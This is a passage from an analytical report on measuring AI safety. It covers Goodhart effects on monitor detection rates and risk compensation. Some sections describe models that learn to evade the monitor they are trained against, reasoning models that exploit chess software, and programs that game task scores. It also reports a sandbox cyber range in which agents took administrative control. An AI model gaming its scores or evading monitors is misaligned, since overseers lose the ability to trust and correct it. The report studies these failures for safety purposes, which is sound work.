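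Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. The outcome is still benign if both follow bell curves and the goal varies more. They also constructed a case in which the average goal falls towards its minimum of zero. In that case, the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low.

In that case, surprisingly, the average goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. Raising the threshold tenfold cuts the average goal about a hundredfold with one tail and about a thousandfold with a lighter one. An analyst therefore has to know both how often large errors occur and whether they occur where the goal is low.

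Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong outcome is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow along any dimension that the proxy leaves out. Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so the breaking point can't be found in advance, and they conclude that developers need to limit optimisation. They also extend the argument to an irreversible loss of control, but this step requires further assumptions about how AI agents behave.

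Their case for a safety margin is reasonable, but their claim about the default is weaker. They acknowledge that their proofs cover only particular distributions. Not knowing the size of a tail isn't evidence that it is heavy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also raises concerns about highly capable systems, but notes that most reward hacking in earlier research was benign and that designers could typically fix it by changing the objective.

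The heavy-tail results do not apply directly to a detection rate, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent and so has no long tail. They are more relevant to severity, where one loss can exceed a thousand others combined. A detection rate can still mislead, but in a simpler way.

### How a better detection rate can hide risk

A target for the detection rate gives developers a reason to focus on failures that are easy to catch, because every failure counts equally. This can break assumption A3, that missed failures are as dangerous as the average failure.

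Suppose a system produces 1,000 failures. 900 are easy to detect, and 5 per cent of those would cause harm. The other 100 are hard to detect, and half of them would cause harm. Without monitoring, the easily detected failures would cause 45 harms and the others 50, for a total of 95.

A monitor catches 891 of 900 easy failures (99 per cent) and 20 of 100 hard ones (20 per cent), for an overall detection rate of 91 per cent. If every detected failure leads to a timely and effective response, the containment formula predicts that harm will fall by 91 per cent, to about 8 cases. But the 9 easy failures and 80 hard ones that escape cause about 40 cases of harm, so harm falls by only 57 per cent.

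The developer now sets a target of raising the overall rate. The table compares two monitors it might build next.

| Monitor | Easy failures caught | Hard failures caught | Overall detection rate | Harms the formula predicts | Harms that occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 99% | 20% | 91.1% | 8.5 | 40.5 |
| Tuned to the target | 100% | 15% | 91.5% | 8.1 | 42.5 |
| Aimed at hard failures | 90% | 100% | 91.0% | 8.6 | 4.5 |

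Even an honest developer that follows the target will choose the second monitor, which is the worst of the three. The third would prevent nearly 90% of the remaining harm, but it scores slightly below the current monitor and misses ten times as many easy failures.

A better target would be the share of potentially harmful failures that the monitor catches, which is 57 per cent for the current monitor and 95 per cent for the third. To calculate it, the developer has to estimate how dangerous each kind of failure is, and people can dispute those estimates or bias them in their own favour. Publishing separate detection rates for easy and hard failures avoids part of this problem.

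### Training a model against its own monitor

Researchers have found that when developers use a monitor's alerts as a training signal, a model can learn to avoid triggering the alerts while continuing to misbehave.

This makes a fall in alerts ambiguous. Suppose a monitor flags 80 bad runs in every 10,000 before training and 8 afterwards. The model may be misbehaving a tenth as often, with *d* unchanged. Or it may be misbehaving as often as before, with *d* a tenth of its old value, in which case training has not reduced the number of failures.

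A developer can distinguish the two by checking the same runs with another monitor, or with human auditors, whose judgements were not used in training. The check works only if the second monitor or the auditors notice what the first monitor misses. A detection rate measured before training is weak evidence about the trained model, so a developer that publishes one should state whether it trained the model against that monitor or a similar one. Improving the monitor is different because it does not reward a model for evading detection. Anthropic did this when it used Apollo Research's planted attacks to strengthen its classifier.

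Plenty of direct evidence shows that AI systems exploit the scores people set for them. Manheim cites Victoria Krakovna's list of examples, which includes a program that returned an empty list, which counts as sorted, and another that deleted the file containing the target output. Maier and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing the race. They also cite an experiment in which recent reasoning models, told to beat a chess program, often exploited flaws in the game's software once they judged they could not win legally.

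In each of these documented AI cases, a system gamed the score for a task. The cases do not show what happens when a company or its staff are under pressure to improve a safety measurement. The best evidence on that comes from other fields and applies to AI only by analogy.

### Ambulances that arrived in just under eight minutes

In the early 2000s, ambulance services in England had to respond within eight minutes to 75 per cent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. The government included the target in public star ratings. A service with no stars faced public shaming, and its chief executive could lose their job.

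*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that 3 of 32 services met the target in 2000–01, before the ratings began, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Part of this improvement was false. Inspectors found that staff at one service had "corrected" times longer than eight minutes to show a faster response, and a reanalysis of data from all the English services found such "corrections" in about a third of them.

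The inspectors found this from the distribution of response times. If nobody alters the records, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly from one second to the next. Some services had a spike just before the eight-minute limit and a sudden drop after it. Where there was a clear break, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. In most cases where they judged the break significant, the actual number was outside the range that chance would explain.

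An odd pattern does not prove gaming. One service's data had spikes at every minute because staff had entered many of the times by hand and rounded them.

The inspectors estimated that corrections had raised reported performance by at most 6 per cent, while performance had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999, so most of the gain was probably real. But with a correction of six percentage points, a service that reached 69 per cent of patients in time could report that it had met the target.

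Staff could also change which calls counted. Each service decided for itself which calls were life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls put in that category varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls afterwards, although the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. A later audit, in 2006, found that 6 of 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately. Some started the clock late, and some changed a call's urgency afterwards to fit the time achieved.

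Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, conclude more generally that when reported performance meets a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether the service has improved or has gamed the figures. Hamblin and Shuker (2020), in *Beyond Targets*, discuss a study that found gaming of a waiting-time target in New Zealand's emergency departments, so the problem is not limited to English ambulances.

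The ambulance target also distorted behaviour even when the records were accurate. Many staff believed that arriving in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if they saved the patient. Some services allegedly moved ambulances into towns, where they could reach most calls quickly, at the expense of rural patients. The equivalent for AI would be a security team that answers simple alerts first, because they are easy to close within the time limit, and leaves a complicated intrusion for later. Its average response time would improve, but *t* would fall for the failures most likely to do serious damage.

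### Texas City and the low injury rate

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City pumped flammable liquid into a tower for over three hours without draining any. The tower overfilled, and the resulting explosions and fires killed 15 people, injured 180 and cost more than $1.5 billion.

In its final report two years later, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded that BP's methods for measuring safety at the site were inadequate. A very low rate of personal injuries had misled the company about process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and accidental chemical releases. Better protective equipment reduces injuries from falls and similar accidents, but it does not fix a faulty level gauge on a tower full of fuel.

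The injury rate was also a poor measure of severity. BP counted injuries per 100 full-time employees each year and gave a death the same weight as an injury. At a site with 2,000 employees, 15 deaths would raise the site's rate by 0.75, as much as 15 minor injuries that met the reporting standard.

In the years before the explosion, the same unit had eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, and most of its start-ups produced high liquid levels in the tower. These events were more relevant warnings, but neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated them. The site's safety campaigns, goals and rewards focused on personal safety and workers' behaviour.

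A separate panel chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker also said, in a statement quoted by CBS News, that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. The Department of Energy (2007), summarising the panel's findings for its own staff, wrote that relying on injury data had created a false sense of confidence.

Unlike in the ambulance case, nobody had to falsify a record for this mistake to happen. It is closest to causal Goodhart, since managers could lower the injury rate without making an explosion less likely. The target was only one of several causes. CSB put cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure first among its organisational findings.

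An AI developer would repeat the mistake if it treated a fall in small billing errors as evidence that its agents were less likely to escape control. Developers who rely on incident counts can easily do this, because only minor incidents are common enough to produce a trend.

### Whether AI companies relabel incidents or report them late

The new disclosure rules create similar incentives. A company could delay the decision that starts a reporting deadline, or it could estimate an incident's damage at slightly under $1 billion to keep it out of the most serious legal category.

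The closest AI parallel so far is California's untested allegation that OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the losses of control it described to investigators. Even if true, the allegation is about incidents the company did not publish, not incidents it gave a milder label. Months passed between some 2026 incidents and their disclosure, but this is not good evidence of late reporting, because a company may have been unaware of the incident for most of that time.

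Regulators could look for the pattern that exposed the ambulance services. They could check whether reports cluster just inside a deadline, whether estimated losses cluster just below a threshold, and how often companies lower an incident's severity rating after first recording it. For OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an auditor could check whether staff dismiss an unusual number of alerts in the last few minutes. But this method needs many records. An ambulance service answers thousands of calls a year, while a regulator may receive only a handful of reports about severe AI incidents and would have to examine each one individually.

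### What each remedy fixes and what it costs

**Hidden tests** work best against regressional Goodhart. If the developer with 20 monitors tests the winner on 50 new planted failures, its score will, on average, return to the true 80 per cent. Hidden tests also make adversarial gaming harder, since nobody can tune a monitor to failures they have not seen. However, a model that recognises a test can still behave differently during it. The main drawback is that someone has to keep writing new tests, because a test becomes less hidden each time a developer sees a score and adjusts its monitor. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test was any good. A hidden test drawn from the same mix of easy and hard failures would give the same misleading 91 per cent.

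Using several measures together can expose causal and adversarial Goodhart. Bevan and Hamblin would supplement the ambulance response-time target with an outcome measure, the share of cardiac arrest patients whose hearts start beating again. If recorded response times improve but this share does not, someone should ask how the service achieved the improvement. An AI developer could similarly compare its response times with the share of failures it contained before they caused harm.

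Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies to reduce error, but this helps less when the proxies' errors are correlated. Averaging four equally accurate measures halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only about 21 per cent if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. Additional measures also take more resources to collect and can make priorities less clear. Critics of Scotland's system for assessing its health service called it too complex for both the public and its own staff.

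Replacing the measure is sometimes better. According to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*, English reviewers later changed the target for the most urgent calls to seven minutes and based it on when the right vehicle arrives. The new measure is closer to what a patient needs.

Random audits deter adversarial gaming because nobody knows in advance which records an auditor will check. When the accuracy of the records is in doubt, a small sample can be enough. If staff have altered 5 per cent of response times, checking 59 records at random against an independent clock gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one alteration.

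Audits take far more work when they are used to find failures that a monitor missed. Suppose the 1,000 failures in the earlier example occurred in a million runs, so that 89 remain among about 999,000 runs with no alert. An auditor would have to read about 34,000 of these runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, which would take roughly 2,800 hours at five minutes per run. Auditors can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from high-risk activity, but they may then miss failures in activity they believed was safe.

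**Outside measurement** also addresses adversarial Goodhart, because the people whose jobs depend on the records no longer keep them. A developer has to give outsiders access to confidential systems, and someone has to pay them without compromising their independence. Outsiders can also make the same mistake as insiders. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US regulator for worker safety, concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates. CSB found that this had reduced its attention to rarer catastrophes like the one at Texas City, so the regulator was relying on much the same proxy as the company.

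Outside measurement also achieves little without enforcement. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but auditors later found that its control room had changed the response times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after the inspectors' report.

All four remedies are weaker against extremal Goodhart, because evidence from ordinary conditions may not hold under greater pressure. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping optimisation early to leave a safety margin. For a response target, managers could tighten the limit in small steps, measure containment after each one, and reverse the last step if containment gets worse. This is slow, and a developer may never see enough incidents to detect a change in *c*.

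A company could avoid most gaming by attaching no consequences to its measurements, but it might then get no improvement. Wales had the same eight-minute ambulance target as England but no star ratings. When the Welsh service missed its target of 75 per cent, officials lowered it to 65 and then 60 per cent, and the service missed those too. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a measurement system needs consequences to have any effect, and that its designers should build in protection against gaming from the start.

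## Risk compensation when protection changes how AI is used

A safeguard can work as well as its tests suggest and still prevent less harm than expected, because people who feel protected may take more risks. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

Under a Goodhart effect, the measurement stops being accurate, so a company might report a detection rate of 90 per cent when the real rate is much lower. Under risk compensation, the monitor does catch 90 per cent of failures, but users give the AI system more work, or riskier work, because they trust the monitor. An auditor can distinguish the two by testing the monitor again with new planted failures. If the test confirms the detection rate but harm has fallen less than predicted, a likely explanation is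 that people have changed how they use the system.

### How much extra risk cancels a safeguard

Total harm is the number of tasks multiplied by the average harm per task. If a safeguard cuts harm per task by a share *r*, total harm returns to its old level once exposure has grown by:

***r* / (1 − *r*)**

| Cut in harm per task | Rise in exposure that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 40% | 67% |
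| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

A smaller rise in exposure offsets only part of the protection. If a safeguard cuts harm per task by 40 per cent and exposure then grows by 25 per cent, total harm falls by 25 per cent, so the extra exposure cancels three-eighths of the benefit. If exposure more than doubles, total harm rises.

People can increase their exposure in several ways, and each affects the containment formula differently:

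- **They give the system more tasks of the same kind.** The formula still gives the right loss per task, but anyone who uses it to predict the total without counting the extra tasks will be wrong.
- **They give it riskier tasks.** This raises the failure rate or the severity of harms, which breaks assumption A1.
- **They stop checking its work.** This raises *h*, the probability that an uncontained failure causes harm, which the formula also holds fixed.

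A full offset can still benefit the people using the system, because a company gains if its agents do 67 per cent more work for the same total harm. The result looks worse to outsiders if they suffer part of the harm while the company keeps the gain.

### What happened on the roads

Peltzman studied safety equipment that the US government began to require in new cars in the 1960s, including seat belts and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without this equipment. Peltzman used data from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths. His analysis of changes over time suggested that fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed, which would be expected if protected drivers took more risks. He did not find that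 pattern when he compared states.

The weak point is the prediction. Anything else that made roads more dangerous after the mid-1960s would look like an effect of safer cars.

Cohen and Einav (2003) had better data for a related question, because American states began requiring people to wear seat belts at different times. They found that greater belt use reduced total deaths, although by less than the US road safety regulator had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts cause careless driving, which should have increased deaths among people outside the car. Careless driving could still have offset a small part of the benefit, but it is unlikely to have offset all of it.

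Risk compensation seems to be larger when people gain more by taking risks. Researchers have found stronger signs of it in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where driving slightly faster can win a race, than among ordinary drivers, who save a few minutes by speeding.

James Hedlund, a traffic safety researcher, proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely, which Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, use in designing a test for language models:

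- **Visibility.** People know that the safeguard is there.
- **Perceived effect.** They feel that it changes their own situation.
- **Motive.** They have something to gain from taking more risk.
- **Control.** They are free to change what they do.

Auto mode in Claude Code, the classifier that replaces users' approval of individual commands, probably meets the first three conditions. Users know about it, it interrupts them less, and it lets them finish work faster. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how much an employer restricts what the agent can access. A programmer who doesn't know about a monitor that silently reads logs can't respond to it, but the managers who installed it do know about it and may decide to deploy more agents. An analyst therefore has to apply the conditions separately to each group of people who could take more risk.

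### A developer's choice between safety and capability

Developers can compensate too. A simple economic model shows when a developer would respond to better safety research by building or releasing something more dangerous.

Let *C* be the extra benefit that a developer gets from its AI if nothing goes wrong, which rises with how capable the AI is and how widely people use it. Let *S* be the amount of safety work that others have done. Suppose the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), so more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. The developer values a catastrophe at zero and life without the AI at *k*. Its expected value is then:

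e^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*)

Setting the derivative with respect to *C* to zero gives the developer's best choice, ***C* = *S* − *k***. If *S* is below *k*, the developer builds nothing risky. Otherwise, the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is:

**e^−(1 − *k*/*S*)**

The effect of more safety work depends on the sign of *k*:

- If *k* is negative, the developer thinks life without the AI is worse than a catastrophe. It offsets only part of the safety work.
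- If *k* is zero, it considers the two equally bad. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe stays at 37 per cent however much safety work others do, which is a full offset.
- If *k* is positive, it prefers life without the AI to a catastrophe, as most people presumably would. More safety work then makes a catastrophe *more* likely.

The last result arises because a developer with a lot to lose won't take the risk at all while the technology is very unsafe, but will once safety work makes it worth taking. Similarly, if aircraft still crashed as often per flight as the first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes in total.

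Flying did become much safer later, and the model can explain this if the developer's gains are limited. With *k* = 10, the table compares unlimited gains with gains capped at 30.

| Safety work *S* | Chosen *C*, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Chosen *C*, limit of 30 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 10 | 61% |
| 40 | 30 | 47% | 30 | 47% |
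| 80 | 70 | 42% | 30 | 69% |
| 160 | 150 | 39% | 30 | 83% |

Once the developer reaches the limit, it has no reason to take more risk, so further safety work reduces risk as intended. A legal cap on capability would have the same effect earlier.

A developer that overestimates how much safety work others have done takes even more risk. A developer that believes *S* is 80 when it is actually 40 chooses a *C* of 70, and the true chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 17 per cent instead of 47. Accurate tests of a model's dangers can therefore reduce risk without making the model safer.

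The exact figures depend on the curve assumed for the probability of avoiding a catastrophe. If that probability were 1 − *C*²/*S*, a developer with a *k* of zero would hold it at 67 per cent instead of 37. The model also describes only the equilibrium. Developers take time to build more capable systems, and the extra safety work reduces risk in the meantime.

The most serious objection is that developers may not be holding back much. Compensation requires a developer that would do more if it feared the consequences less. A developer already building as fast as money and hardware allow is at the limit in the table, so safety work can only help. Safety frameworks do require restraint on paper. OpenAI's, for instance, requires adequate safeguards before a High-capability model is deployed, so better safeguards allow earlier deployment. How much compensation this rule produces depends on how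 often it delays a release.

Safety research also gives developers a more accurate and more widely shared understanding of the risk. When several developers compete, the one that most underestimates the risk is the most likely to go ahead. Research that brings their estimates closer together could therefore make everyone safer, even if it reassured some developers.

Another objection is that the model attributes disagreement between developers and safety researchers to their values, when many of them want much the same thing and disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. That may be true, but the effect remains, because in this model a developer that always thinks its AI is twice as safe as it is still responds to more safety work in the same direction. Misjudging how much each *additional* piece of safety work helps matters more.

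### How expected loss changes with automation

Srivastava and Sah, whose loss identity separates failures from the harm they cause, also propose a number that looks useful for measuring compensation. The elasticity of loss with respect to automation is the percentage change in expected loss when automation rises by 1 per cent. They score automation, *A*, from 0 to 1, taking the highest of three ratings: how much authority the system has to make decisions, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect its failures. Because they assume that automation leaves the failure rate and severity alone, the elasticity depends only on *P*(H | F), the probability that a failure causes harm:

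**elasticity = change in log *P*(H | F) / change in log *A***

In Srivastava and Sah's invented example of a lender, *P*(H | F) rises from 0.15 to 0.85 when automation rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The average elasticity between those points is log(0.85/0.15) / log(0.9/0.1), or about 0.79, so a 10 per cent rise in automation would increase the expected loss by about 8 per cent. Srivastava and Sah do not estimate this elasticity from data.

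With that figure, we can calculate how much added automation would cancel a safeguard's benefit. Suppose a safeguard halves *P*(H | F) at every level of automation, and the lender responds by raising automation from 0.3 to 0.9. Tripling automation multiplies the loss by 3^0.79, or about 2.4, so even with the safeguard the loss is about 19 per cent higher than at the start. Predicting whether the lender would respond this way requires a second number, for how much automation rises when a safeguard improves, and nobody has estimated that either.

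The rating scale for decision authority is also a problem. It has only three values: 0 if a person decides, 0.5 if a person approves the system's decision, and 1 if the system decides alone. Nothing shows that a system rated 1 is twice as automated as one rated 0.5. Changing the 0.5 rating to 0.3 would change the elasticity even if the systems stayed the same.

Assuming a constant failure rate leaves out much of what risk compensation would do. A lender that trusts its automation may test it less, which Srivastava and Sah suspect happened at Knight Capital, and may use it on unusual applications where it makes more mistakes. They acknowledge that firms may also choose automation for higher-stakes work, which would raise severity, and that the failure rate could instead fall if firms test highly automated systems more thoroughly. A complete elasticity of expected loss would add the elasticities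 of the failure rate, *P*(H | F) and severity. If the failure rate had an elasticity of 0.2, raising automation from 0.1 to 0.9 would increase it from 3 to 4.7 per cent, and the lender's expected loss would be $1,979 per decision instead of the $1,275 they calculate.

Their own theory implies that firms will compensate. They show that a firm minimising its total costs should automate less when failures are more common, so a firm with a more reliable model should automate more. Suppose each harm costs $50,000, *P*(H | F) equals *A*, and oversight costs $1,000 × (1 − *A*)² per decision.

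| Failure rate | Cheapest level of automation | Expected loss per decision | Loss plus oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.25 | $375 | $938 |
| 2% | 0.50 | $500 | $750 |
| 1% | 0.75 | $375 | $438 |

Cutting the model's failure rate from 3 to 2 per cent raises the expected loss by a third, because the firm responds by reducing oversight. It saves more on oversight than the expected loss rises, so its total cost still falls. This is a good decision if the firm pays for all the harm, but if borrowers pay, the reduced oversight that followed the model's improvement leaves them worse off.

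### The argument that safety measures make catastrophe worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) take this line of thought much further in *AI Safety*, with an argument they call a climb to Armageddon. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't stop her falling, but it will let her climb higher first, so she will probably die instead of breaking a few bones.

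The argument about AI has the same structure:

- **Certain failure.** AI will eventually suffer a safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
- **Comparison.** Safety measures increase the power we expect AI to have at its first failure.
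- **Common decency.** We should not do things that we expect to make the world worse.

These premises imply that we should not provide AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and challenge the reader to say which premise is false. They don't apply the argument to safety measures in general, since sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not make them more dangerous later.

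This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the safety measure is certain to fail. Suppose AI without the measure is certain to kill 10,000 people, while AI with it would kill 100,000 if the measure failed, but the chance of it ever failing is only 5 per cent. The measure then lowers the expected number of deaths from 10,000 to 5,000. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, that near-perfect control gets harder to achieve while causing damage takes no precision, and that even if defences kept pace with dangers on average, they would sometimes fall behind.

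These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they do not make failure certain. A constant risk of 1 per cent a year eventually leads to failure, but a risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every year adds up to less than 2 per cent over all time. Nobody knows whether the risk from AI could fall that fast.

**Getting worse** assumes that the size of the first failure indicates how bad the whole outcome will be. Cappelen and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack 15 times larger, but 2,000 more people live. They reply that we can't be sure later AI disasters will happen regardless, and that an early disaster might prevent a bigger one.

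The premise also depends on damage continuing to grow as AI becomes more powerful. They concede that if damage has a maximum, the argument no longer holds once AI is powerful enough to reach it. After that, postponing failure only gives people more time. They doubt that a maximum exists, because some outcomes may be worse than everyone dying.

We could also try to limit the damage a failure does. Cappelen and colleagues object that such measures may make the date of failure less predictable, which is dangerous when damage grows quickly. If damage is the square of the number of years before failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while equal chances of failure in year 5 and year 15 give an average of 125. But this comparison counts only the change in timing. If the measures also halved the damage whenever failure came, the average would be 62.5.

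Chalk helps a climber go higher, but some AI safety measures stop developers from building more powerful systems. A pause in development does this while it lasts, and a limit on how capable a system may be does it beyond a set level. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. Their argument is therefore against measures that let developers keep making AI more powerful, and it may even support a pause.

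For other measures, the premise can hold in two ways. AI's power may keep rising independently of safety measures while those measures delay the failure. Or, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest, AI that seems safe may attract more funding and so progress faster. That would be risk compensation by investors and developers, but Cappelen and colleagues provide no data on how strong the response is.

Experience with smaller failures gives the argument mixed support. OpenAI tightened its monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion, which did limited damage. This suggests that an early failure can be useful, which the argument depends on. But it also shows developers improving their safeguards after failures that cause far fewer than 10,000 deaths, which makes a later catastrophe less certain.

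### What people and AI systems do when they feel protected

There is little direct evidence of risk compensation with AI. In usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new Claude Code users let the agent act without approving individual steps in about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they seem to have switched from approving every step to watching and intervening.

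These figures do not isolate the effect of a safeguard. Users may have learned which tasks the agent does well, or people who trusted it from the start may have been more likely to keep using it. Anthropic's later test with paid testers rules out some of these explanations, because the testers' detection rate fell within a single session. But the testers received no new safeguard during that session. They probably got tired of reading requests, which would weaken supervision whether or not they felt protected.

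Driver assistance raises a similar difficulty. In a small month-long trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers using a system that keeps the car in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning. They had gained experience and trust over the month, but the system also did part of the driving, so they had less to do.

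An older study of taxis in Munich comes closer to isolating the effect of a safeguard, because anti-lock brakes help in an emergency but don't drive the car. It compared taxis with anti-lock brakes to otherwise identical taxis without them. Both groups had about the same accident rate, and drivers with anti-lock brakes braked harder and took corners more sharply. This is good evidence that risk compensation can cancel a real improvement, at least among professional drivers who earn more by driving faster.

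Malberg and colleagues also tested 20 language models in place of people, giving them pairs of nearly identical management decisions. In the test for risk compensation, only one version of each pair included a rule that reduced risk. GPT-4o scored 0.29 on a scale where 0 means the rule made no difference and 1 is the largest possible shift towards risk. The comparison isolates the rule's effect because the model has no experience of the rule and does not get better at the task. But it measures a stated choice by a 2024 model, which is weak evidence about how managers behave.

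*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports a more dramatic result, which Fukui calls alignment backfire. He put groups of ten AI agents in a simulated residential facility, where an authority figure coerced the residents more and more severely over 15 turns. In each group, he instructed none, two, five, eight or all ten of the agents to refuse harmful acts and protect vulnerable people. He then scored each conversation with an index that rose with private thoughts and sexual words and fell with protective words.

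In English, giving the instruction to all ten agents lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations compared with giving it to none. In Japanese, it raised the index by 0.77 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 1.92). Fukui attributes this to the kind of protective language the agents used. In Japanese, about 89 per cent of it appealed to group harmony, compared with 41 per cent in English, where agents more often defended a particular person.

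There are several reasons for caution:

- The abstract describes all four of Fukui's studies as preregistered, but the text says that the first, which found the backfire, was exploratory. None of the four hypotheses from its pilot held up.
- The index counts words and can rise because agents think privately more often. At the point where the coercion became intimate, fully instructed Japanese groups refused 74 per cent of the time, twice the English rate, although Fukui considers their refusals too vague to help anyone.
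- The backfire appeared in only one of three models, Llama 3.3 70B. The other two are a weak test of it, however, because the instruction did not reliably make them use more protective language.

Fukui randomised which agents received the instruction, so experience, trust and better performance cannot explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't measure risk compensation, because every group faced the same scripted events and agents could not take on more work or choose more dangerous tasks. Fukui suggests that the agents treated their own reassuring words as proof that everyone was safe, but he did not test this. The result is better evidence that a safeguard's side effects can vary by language.

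### A study that could isolate the effect

To measure risk compensation, researchers have to separate what a safeguard does from what people do because they know about it. They could recruit companies that use the same coding agent and randomly assign teams to four groups:

| | Team not told of a safeguard | Team told of a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **No safeguard** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Safeguard running** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

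Comparing group 3 with group 1 gives the technical effect of the safeguard. Comparing group 4 with group 3 gives the effect of knowing about the safeguard, because both groups have the same protection. Group 2 shows how people behave when they believe they have protection that does not exist, so this group would have to work in a copy of the company's systems where nothing could do real damage.

Suppose group 1 has 50 harms per 1,000 user-weeks, group 3 has 30 and group 4 has 42. The safeguard alone cuts harm by 40 per cent, but harm falls by only 16 per cent among teams that know about it. These teams have offset 60 per cent of the protection, as we would expect if their exposure rose by 40 per cent.

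The researchers would need to keep the model version fixed, so that any change in people's behavior was not a response to a better agent. They would assign whole teams to groups, since colleagues talk to each other. The safeguard would also have to work silently, perhaps by reversing damage in the background, because group 3 would soon notice one that visibly blocked commands.

Measuring only harm would show that teams had compensated but not how, so the researchers should also record how many tasks each team gives the agent, what permissions the agent has, how much damage each task could do and how often people check the results. The study should run for several months because people may take time to notice that they are safer. Distinguishing 30 harms from 42 with 80 per cent power would take about 4,000 user-weeks in each group, or about 330 people for 12 weeks. It would take more if members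 of the same team behave alike.

A company could run a simpler experiment while introducing a new safeguard. It would install the safeguard in randomly chosen teams without telling them, wait a few months, and then announce it to half of them. If only the informed teams began granting their agents wider permissions, the company would have measured the first step of risk compensation without withholding protection from anyone who would otherwise have had it.

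## Whether simulations can test policies against catastrophe

A company can test a safeguard against ordinary harms by giving it to some teams and not others, then counting the harms in each group. Nobody can run this experiment on catastrophes, because even one would be unacceptable and comparing two policies would take dozens. Researchers have to compare the policies in simulated disasters instead.

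A simulation lacks *construct validity* if it doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure, and it lacks *external validity* if its result doesn't hold outside the simulation. For example, a fire drill that times how long people take to reach the car park is a decent measure of evacuation speed, but the result may not hold in a real fire if everyone knew about the drill in advance.

### Four meanings of "simulation"

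| Method | What is real | What it can establish | What may not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox test | The AI system | What an agent does in an artificial environment | Its behaviour among real people and live defenders |
| Policy model | Nothing, though real data may set some inputs | What follows from stated assumptions about developers, regulators and attackers | Any result that depends on how people respond to a policy |
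| Human exercise | The people, and often their plans | Whether people can carry out a plan | Their speed and choices in a real emergency |
| Language-model exercise | The language models | How those models act in assigned roles | Claims about how people or governments would act |

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a good example of a sandbox test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional research company that had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Agents had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished,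 while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

This is a valid test of whether a model can find its own way through a hardened network, but a set-up error gave the agents access to internal systems from the start, so it is a poor test of whether a model could break in from outside. The network had automated protection but no human responders, so the result can't be used to estimate *t*, the timely response probability. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the National Cyber Security Centre's warning that the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But the centre thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the test could overstate or understate the danger to a given company.

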